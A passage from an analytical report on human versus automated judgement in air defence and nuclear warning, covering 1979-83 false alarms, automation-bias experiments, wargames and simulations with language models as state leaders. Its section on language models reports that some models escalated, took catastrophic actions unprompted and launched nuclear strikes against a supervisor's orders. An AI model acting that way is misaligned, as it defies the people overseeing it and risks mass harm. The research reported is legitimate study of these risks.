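| Gettysburg | IFF faults | Little joint training, an uncirculated plan, a change of shift |

The Gettysburg is a useful test because Ding did not base the theory on it. The fleet-wide IFF fault fits the theory well, as does a public summary that discusses the sailors but omits the software. But the Navy says its contractors corrected the faults quickly once it paid them to, which suggests the problem was sometimes a lack of urgency rather than a design that had become too costly to change. The theory explains less about the Stark, whose crew had left a working defence on standby.

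A more basic weakness in Ding's evidence is that the waterfall method was normal for American weapons. The Patriot software that misidentified two aircraft also helped to intercept nine missiles, so the method cannot by itself explain why one engagement failed and another succeeded. To show that the method causes accidents, a researcher would have to compare these systems with others developed differently. Ding has one such case, a planning tool that Air Force programmers built with constant advice from its users. The tool failed under the load of the 2021 evacuation from Kabul, and the programmers repaired it within 12 hours. The quick repair is encouraging, but the tool scheduled flights and did not have to identify targets.

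### Engagements that nobody investigates

Comparing people with machines requires knowing how often each misses a real attack and how often each fires at a friend, in similar conditions. Accident reports cover only some of the failures. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, but that figure does not include how many friendly aircraft the crews had correctly left alone. There is also no count of the times Kuwaiti pilots met American jets and held their fire.

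Accident reports leave out successes, which could bias a comparison of human supervision and automation in either direction. If a Patriot operator in 2003 noticed a false track and stopped the launch, there was no wreckage to investigate, so the reports probably make human supervision look less useful than it is. They also omit cases in which an automatic system stopped a missile that a person would have missed. Near misses are also hard to count. Hawley knew of several from the 1991 war only as anecdotes, and the F-16 case became public after a pilot had fired on an American battery.

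Even with a complete count, some errors would be hard to attribute to either people or machines. A computer classified the Tornado as a missile and soldiers fired at it, so the accident could be attributed to the machine, the crew or both. The nine successful interceptions in that war are also hard to attribute, because the computers performed most of the tasks while people supervised.

Tests could fill part of the gap if different crews faced the same mixture of friends and enemies, with and without automation. Past tests have often been too easy to allow that comparison. Hawley watched testers rewrite events in the 2006 Patriot trial to work around poorly trained crews. The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, found that crews in Aegis trials could predict roughly when and from where the next attack would come.

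## The record of nuclear warning systems

Air defence crews meet real targets in wartime, but the officers who watch for a nuclear attack have only dealt with tests, faults and false alarms. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about signs of a possible missile attack on North America. Declassified memos and official inquiries show how they handled the most serious of these alarms.

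### Three kinds of conference

The United States watched for missiles with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and with ground radars, which track the missile itself. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland.

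Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that all four posts also received some data directly from the satellites and from radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, so an officer could check NORAD's result against that data.

If the data were threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a *missile display conference*, a call between duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a *threat assessment conference* followed. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

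| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Phillips's Harvard Crimson article *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* reports 148 possible threats and five threat assessments. The senators' yearly figures add up to 147 possible threats. The fifth threat assessment is an alarm on 6 June 1980, which GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also counts. But according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, the response did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, so the correct number of assessments is probably four.

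Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to twelve a day in early 1980, an increase that Hart and Goldwater do not explain. All of these conferences followed a real signal or a change to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data by themselves. NORAD estimated that this happened perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it before June 1980.

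Real objects in the sky triggered two of the four threat assessments. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, called it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that the staff could have put the president on the line at once, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

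In March 1980 the Soviet navy fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in training. The possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive records that a conference called to assess the launch ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then Strategic Air Command (SAC) had changed its readiness and the president's emergency command aircraft had begun to roll.

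### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new software with a simulated world war, which the U.S. Space Force says should have run on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack appeared on the live displays instead, and NORAD's computers automatically passed it to the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that earlier false warnings had looked like local faults, but this one had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

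The fullest official account is a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on 12 days later in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but in less than a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. The Pentagon nevertheless called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the test data and eight for NORAD's assessment. The six and eight minutes may refer to different decisions.

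Meanwhile ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. What the nuclear forces did is less clear. Phillips reports that the alarm alerted the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had ordered any increase in the alert of nuclear forces. Brown had access to the records but also a reason to reassure the president. According to notes in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, found the memo so vague that it was "not possible to figure out what happened", and Carter wrote that officials should have told him immediately.

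The best-known account of this alarm may include details from another one. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, heard the story from Brzezinski and wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account. The missile counts fit the November display poorly. An alarm the following June did come in the middle of the night, with displays full of 2s, and Odom listened to that conference, so Brzezinski or Gates may have merged the two.

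Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. Afterward it got a test facility outside the mountain, which GAO says cost $16 million.

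Brown had assured Carter in November that new rules for connecting the test computer had ruled out a recurrence. But test data entered the live system again on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. In the second case, staff at a satellite station in Australia had followed mistaken orders and put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted.

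### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, dates the first false display to 28 May. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the reserve centre's screen showed 9,000. The display ended before anyone alerted any forces. The next alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The timeline below combines Brown's memo with NORAD's chronology, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*.

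| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then quickly 200 |
| 2 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display starts to show 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
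| 24 | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 28 to 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's screen had cleared soon after the first alarm, and its commander told the crews to turn off their engines but stay aboard. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defence secretary, the president's emergency aircraft taxied into position and held there. The New York Times reported that missile crews also went to a higher state of alert, which the fact sheet does not mention.

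Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and did not develop as they would in an attack. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. But NORAD's screen received its data by another route and stayed clear, so its officers could not see what their computer was sending out.

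The procedures continued after officers recognized the error. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the rules, such a conference also required the Pacific Command's aircraft to launch. The senators say the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

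NORAD then added software to catch the error and returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of 6 June, the software failed to stop a new false warning. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed six and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. After two minutes, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The duty officers' conference ended after four minutes, but the false numbers continued for another ten, and SAC continued its alert until minute 17.

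NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It later changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The posts also kept a telephone line open to one another. Engineers blamed the 46-cent chip, though Brown told Carter in July that they could not make it fail again.

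### Launch on warning in practice

SAC's controller was in the loop on 3 June, but was following an instruction to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, which a machine could also have done. Brown (1980) explained in *False Missile Alerts* that the instruction was given because all the bombers by then waited on the ground, where their crews had to react to every warning, however unlikely, or risk losing the aircraft. In the 1950s and 1960s, some armed bombers had always been in the air.

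SAC could reverse this precaution, and did so twice on 3 June, first by stopping the engines and later by sending the crews back to barracks. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. No American president has had to decide whether to launch on warning, so the incidents tested the warning system and the protective measures but not that decision. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared NORAD's computer to a burglar alarm and saw no serious risk that it would cause a launch.

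Bruce Blair was less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that war plans of the late 1970s gave more weight to launching under attack, which weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Bartholomew was right that the computer had no direct role in a decision to retaliate, but it would have supplied much of the evidence for a decision that a president had to make in a few minutes.

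### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning from a Soviet satellite system that had recently entered service, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. UPI (2019) attributes the false alarm to sunlight on high clouds.

Petrov had a harder problem than the Americans did in 1980. They could compare a faulty message with working sensors, but his sensor itself was wrong. Ground radars could not have checked the report until several minutes later, when any missiles would have come over the horizon. He had to judge whether the warning made sense as an attack, and he decided that five missiles were too few.

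Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an attack at the time. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's "main objective" from 1981 not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. An officer who shared this fear might have been more willing to believe the satellite warning. But even a frightened officer could have accepted Petrov's reasoning, because Soviet leaders feared an attack large enough to disarm the country.

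The alarm became public only in the 1990s, and Petrov's reasons come from interviews he gave years afterwards. No Soviet record as detailed as the American papers has been published to check them against. People who made a good decision under pressure may later remember their reasons as clearer than they were. Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported the attack as real.

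### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter in the 1980s, largely because it feared losing its leaders in an American strike. Documents from 1983 published by the National Security Archive suggest that the military leadership genuinely feared a surprise attack.

According to the National Security Archive, the system would check for conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If the conditions were met, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders in flight to the missiles in their silos. The officers would therefore decide whether to send the order, and the rockets would relay it automatically.

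It is hard to tell how much those officers could decide. They would have been cut off from their superiors, with instructions for exactly this situation and perhaps no other source of information. Blair was uneasy that launch orders depended on so few people and so much automation. If Perimeter was normally off and leaders had to switch it on during a crisis, it could not have started a war by mistake at other times. It may have been operating as late as the early 1990s, but Russia has not declassified the records that could show how it developed.

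Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so it was not a launch-on-warning system. It could have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because Soviet leaders who trusted it to retaliate even if they died could have waited to see whether an alarm was real.

### What stopped the alarms

Hart and Goldwater credited people with stopping the alarms of June 1980. The electronic part of the system had produced false data, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". They concluded that the system as a whole had worked and that the country had never been close to nuclear war. Brown went further and told Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. The fact that nobody called a missile attack conference supports their view.

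The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 are only moderate evidence for relying on human judgement. Officers found the errors by comparing NORAD's output with the sensor data, which a simple program could also have done. If SAC had automated that comparison before June 1980, its crews might have stayed in their barracks. These two cases are better evidence for giving users independent access to the sensor data. The alarm of October 1979 and Petrov's in 1983 support human judgement more strongly, because the sensor data itself was misleading.

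The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose history of close calls favoured the theory of normal accidents, rejects the official optimism. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have made officers more nervous and led them to launch bombers or worse. Such a coincidence is easy to imagine. If the March 1980 training launch had happened during the June alarm, SAC would have received false numbers from NORAD while the sensors detected real missiles.

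The Soviet Union might also have reacted to the American precautions. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet concern understandable and was troubled by American complacency. In June, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own alert level, and an unnamed defence official could not rule it out.

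Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, a failure to respond to a real attack. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the false data, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. On 3 June the threat assessment conference started 24 minutes after the first display, by which time real submarine-launched missiles would have landed. It probably started late because hardly anyone believed the warning. But an enemy who knew of this disbelief could try to exploit it by sending false warnings before an attack.

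### What an automatic reply would have done

An automatic system's response would have depended on the rule its designers gave it.

| Alarm | Reply to any warning | Reply if a separate sensor confirms | Reply after explosions and loss of leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979, falling rocket body | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| November 1979, test data | Launch | No launch if the sensor data bypass NORAD's computer | No launch |
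| March 1980, Soviet training | Launch | Possible launch | No launch |
| May and June 1980, failed chip | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| September 1983, Soviet satellites | Launch | No launch if radar has to confirm | No launch |

Engineers would be unlikely to let a machine retaliate after any warning at all, though SAC used a similar rule for its bombers. Under such a rule, even the alarm of 28 May could have started a war, because a machine could have acted on a six-second display that was too brief for people to act on.

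Requiring confirmation would have prevented most of these launches, as the base-rate calculation for independent sensors suggests. In November 1979, it would have worked only if the machine took its confirmation directly from the sensors. The simulated attack included hundreds of artificial launch messages, and a machine that checked within the same computer might have accepted them as confirmation. Confirmation would have helped least in March 1980, because the missiles were real and the uncertainty was about where they would land. Two sensors could have correctly detected the missiles without showing that they were part of an attack.

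A rule like Perimeter's passes all five tests, but it would not save missiles in silos from a first strike. It also needs reliable evidence of explosions. On 3 June the Pentagon's display showed that 220 missiles had already landed, so one of the rule's conditions would have been met if a machine had relied on that message for evidence of impacts.

These comparisons include no real attacks because none occurred. They can show which rules would have led to a response to a false alarm, but not how often a cautious rule would prevent a response to a real attack.

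### Secrecy and small numbers

Four threat assessment conferences are too few to show that such alarms always end safely. Even if each had a 50% chance of leading to a missile attack conference, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of them did. The longer record also shows no missile attack conference up to 1980, but without earlier counts of the lower-level conferences, it is unclear how often officers had come close to holding one. Blair reported that warning failures continued after 1980 without leading to alert measures.

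Officials also had reasons to keep alarms quiet. Brown told Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would make its repairs with as little publicity as possible. Brzezinski, in *Missile Warning Incident*, described a summary for Congress that could also serve as a press release if the June alarm leaked. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until 2012. In January 2025 the government declassified *False Missile Alerts*, a Department of Defense progress report from June 1980, but still withheld the passage on what commanders should do when a warning arrives.

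## Experiments and wargames

Each of the nuclear alarms happened once, so nobody can find out whether a different officer or machine would have changed the outcome. In an experiment, researchers can put hundreds of people in the same situation and change one thing at a time. They have tested whether people overrule a machine that is wrong, and whether leaders who fear losing control of their forces turn to automation. They have also used simulated crises to study machine speed and the choices AI language models make when in charge.

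### Judging aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured automation bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

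In about eight of every nine rounds, an adviser recommended one of the two options after the participant answered, and the participant could switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was correct.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers estimate that people with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimate for those with the most background is based on few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000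 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

Switching is a rough measure of automation bias, because some participants who switched were accepting correct advice. The participants were also poor at the task. On the untimed practice pictures, they averaged 2.65 correct out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to trust an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively.

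In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking carefully at the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent.

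Those percentages appear to cover all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including the half in which its advice was right. For the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. If an air defence computer misidentified one aircraft in 100, a crew that accepted its mistakes as often as the cadets did would accept about eight mistakes in every 10,000 identifications. A crew that behaved like the public would accept about 18.

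People can also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, by rejecting a machine's correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report almost the same rate of this error among the cadets (44.4 per cent) as among the public (45.1 per cent). These figures are hard to interpret, but they more likely include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Otherwise, if the advice was right in only half of the rounds, both groups would have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations.

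The cadets' advantage over the public might come from their training. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), while young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. But after controlling for West Point, neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice, which makes it doubtful that lessons about AI explain the difference. The cadets, who volunteered for a small bonus on their course marks, may have tried harder. They also took the test three years after the public did.

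The adviser in this experiment was wrong about half the time, and an air defence computer with that error rate would never enter service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that had seen thousands of correct identifications might therefore accept a wrong one more readily than the cadets did. Hawley had a similar fear about Patriot crews. The experiment also left out errors of omission, such as a sentry ignoring a strange sound because no alarm has gone off.

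### Teams that might lose control of their weapons

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how the fear of losing control affects leaders. They ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included military officers, diplomats, technologists and students, and 71 per cent were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

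The researchers varied what they told each team about nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders order a launch. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The other teams learned both things or neither. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region. In the second, which 97 of the teams played, it invaded and considered a nuclear strike.

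No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. Nine did in the second, and all nine had the cyber weapon. If about half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it is around 1 in 500. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21 per cent of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of those that were. That difference is only a few teams and could easily be chance.

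Teams that were only vulnerable became more cautious. In the first crisis, 60 per cent of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, as did 48 per cent in the second. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". The teams' caution counts against the theory that a state which fears losing its weapons will rush to use them.

Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or by pre-delegating authority to launch. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" did this but give no count in the text. They quote four such plans, all from the 59 vulnerable teams, so at least about 7 per cent of those teams did it. They also give no figure for teams that were not vulnerable, so it is impossible to calculate how much vulnerability increased the appeal of automation.

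The four plans are still worrying. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders", and another would switch its command system to an autonomous level. A third would announce that all its nuclear sites could launch on their own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The fourth told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war.

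At least two of these teams meant to tell their enemy about the arrangement. This is Schelling's idea of strengthening a threat by giving up the power to back down, and the players came up with it under the pressure of a three-hour game. The experiment is good evidence that people in this position think of automation, but much weaker evidence of how often a government would choose it.

Each team wrote one plan per crisis and no opponent responded, so the players did not face the consequences of their choices. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, because if it had no effect on the players, a weaker one probably would not either. A state with several independent ways to send a launch order would have less reason to fear such an attack.

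In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider recommends thinking about nuclear forces as networks of this kind, which can keep working after losing one part. A larger network would reduce the need for automatic retaliation, but it also costs more, gives intruders more ways in, and makes it harder for leaders to be sure that only the right people can order a launch.

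### One game about machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which human players on both sides used many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show the other side how determined they were, as some of Schneider's teams did with automatic retaliation.

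RAND's researchers called the work exploratory. One game that escalates proves very little, because it is consistent with any true escalation rate from about 2.5 to 100 per cent. The researchers also did not run a matching game in which the same players faced the same crisis with slower machines, so nobody can tell whether the conflict would have escalated anyway.

A better test would resemble Schneider's, with many teams facing the same crisis. Researchers would randomly choose which teams' weapons could respond immediately and which had to wait an hour. RAND's game is useful mainly because it shows that the spirals in models of interacting machines can also arise when people set the rules and watch the result. It also showed that leaders may increase autonomy during a crisis to send a message, a possibility those models leave out.

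### Language models as leaders

A language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text in reply. Researchers can cheaply and repeatedly simulate crises in which language models make all the decisions. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider lists human players among the features that define a wargame, so these simulations are not strictly wargames. They test how software behaves, and show how people behave only if the two behave alike.

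Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early simulations. In each run, a single model played all eight countries in a fictional world for 14 days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in scenarios that began calmly, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario.

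*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first and that the researchers found no pattern that predicted the escalation. The summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training in which people rate a model's answers. This suggests that escalation depends partly on how a company trains its model.

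Escalation also depends on which model is used and which country it represents. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 international scenarios. A small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain.

Few of these studies compare the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in particular actions, and could be more aggressive. When the researchers asked a model to imitate a team, its imaginary members hardly argued, and it made no significant difference whether they were pacifists or sociopaths. In Schneider's game, by contrast, one player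 who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached", a check on aggressive members that a simulated team lacks if it never argues.

Elbaum and Panter tried to make Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, less aggressive without retraining it. They used a version of Rivera's simulation, beginning from the calm start. In some runs they lowered the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. In others they kept the temperature high and added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

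| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 per cent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 per cent |
| Instruction to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28 per cent |
| Instruction to think through de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 per cent |

Making the model write out a de-escalation strategy helped much more than giving it a short summary of research on escalation, which lowered the score by only 8 per cent. The model took about six nuclear actions in ten runs without any changes, and none when instructed to think about de-escalation.

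The scoring may explain part of the effect of temperature. A nuclear attack can add as many as 60 points, while the most peaceful actions subtract two, so a few extreme choices can dominate the average. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely choices rarer. But if a model's most likely choice were to attack, lowering the temperature would make it attack more often.

The experiment also gave all eight countries the same calming instructions. In a real crisis, a government could instruct only its own model, and its rival might tell another model to win. In the simple spiral model, one side's restraint can be enough, but Elbaum and Panter did not test this. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country could have scored well by surrendering. With the best instruction, the countries were still escalating by the fourteenth day, though about 40 per cent less than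 before.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that aggressive behaviour in one simulation is not a fixed property of a model. But if 50 words can make a model much less aggressive, a careless or hostile user could probably make it more aggressive just as easily.

### Whether newer models behave differently

Companies have long since replaced the models that Rivera and colleagues tested, and tests of newer models have produced conflicting results. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models, including o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem before they answer. Fujimoto and Benz report that these models sometimes took catastrophic actions without instruction, that better reasoning did not prevent this, and that models could launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

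In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published simulations of nuclear crises with newer models. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes how experiments of this kind led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI systems that threatened nuclear strikes and behaved erratically. The headlines are poor evidence, because a threat is much less serious than an attack and can even help to prevent one.

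In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and expected similar results. Over several turns, the states made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The lack of escalation surprised League and Dawson so much that they tried raising the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

The models, scenarios and available actions all differed between studies, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this game that newer models have become safe, or from Payne's that they have become more dangerous. To show a trend, researchers would have to run the same simulation, with the same instructions, on each new generation of models. A ministry planning to use a model would similarly need to rerun the same test after every update, in the exact setting where it intended to use the model.

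### Control and realism

| Study | Who decided | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | People with some background in AI switched most | Participants barely beat guessing |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young adults | Cadets followed about 8 per cent of wrong AI advice, the public 18 | The adviser was wrong half the time |
| Schneider and colleagues | 115 teams | At least 4 of 59 vulnerable teams automated or pre-delegated | No full count and no opponent |
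| RAND | Players in one game | Machine speed led to escalation | No comparison game |
| Rivera and colleagues | Five language models | All escalated at first | The models are out of date |
| Elbaum and Panter | One small language model | Simple changes cut escalation by up to 57 per cent | Every country got the same changes |

The aircraft experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose the advice at random and knew the right answer. These experiments are also the least like a crisis. Schneider's game kept the random assignment and let team members argue with each other, but there were no right answers to compare their decisions with. RAND's players could react to each other, but the game allowed no comparison. Researchers can easily simulate thousands of crises with language models, though the results apply only to the models and instructions tested.

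None of these studies put people in a simulated nuclear crisis with advice from a fast, usually accurate machine, the case that matters most for keeping a person in the loop. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* argues for wargames designed to identify the dangers of AI's influence on human nuclear decisions. Such a game could give some teams a correct warning system and others a faulty one, and measure how often those with the faulty system noticed the fault.

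Even that game would not reproduce a real crisis, because researchers cannot ethically make people believe that missiles are coming, and governments keep the real systems secret. Real crises are also hard to learn from because, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out, there is often no way to know whether a threat prevented an attack.

Wargames hold people's attention better than surveys. In a comparison by Schneider and colleagues, 97.5 per cent of wargame players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of people who took a matching survey. But the players knew that nobody would die, and real danger could change their choices in either direction. Leaders would probably hesitate more than players if they had to kill millions of people, but if they expected to lose contact with their forces, they would also have a stronger reason to hand over authority than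 players in a three-hour game.

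## Automated response in current use and planning

Network defenders already let software block attacks without human approval. The United States is considering missile interceptors in orbit that would leave a person about half a minute to decide, or no time at all. In the United States' war with Iran in 2026, people were supposed to approve every strike, but software helped them prepare more than 1,000 in a day.

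### Cyber defence

Security software can block a connection, lock an account or *isolate* a computer (cut it off from the rest of the network). A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that if a person has to approve such steps, that person limits how fast the response can be. Suppose software takes one second to spot an intrusion and one second to isolate the computer, while an analyst takes five minutes to approve. Approval accounts for more than 99 per cent of the delay, and making the software ten times faster would save less than two seconds.

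The same essay cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection of one minute for 2028 only extends the trend. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* instead gives the average time between the release of a fix and an attack, which was 63 days in 2018 and has since become negative, meaning that attackers on average now strike before a fix is available. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could greatly lower such an average. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

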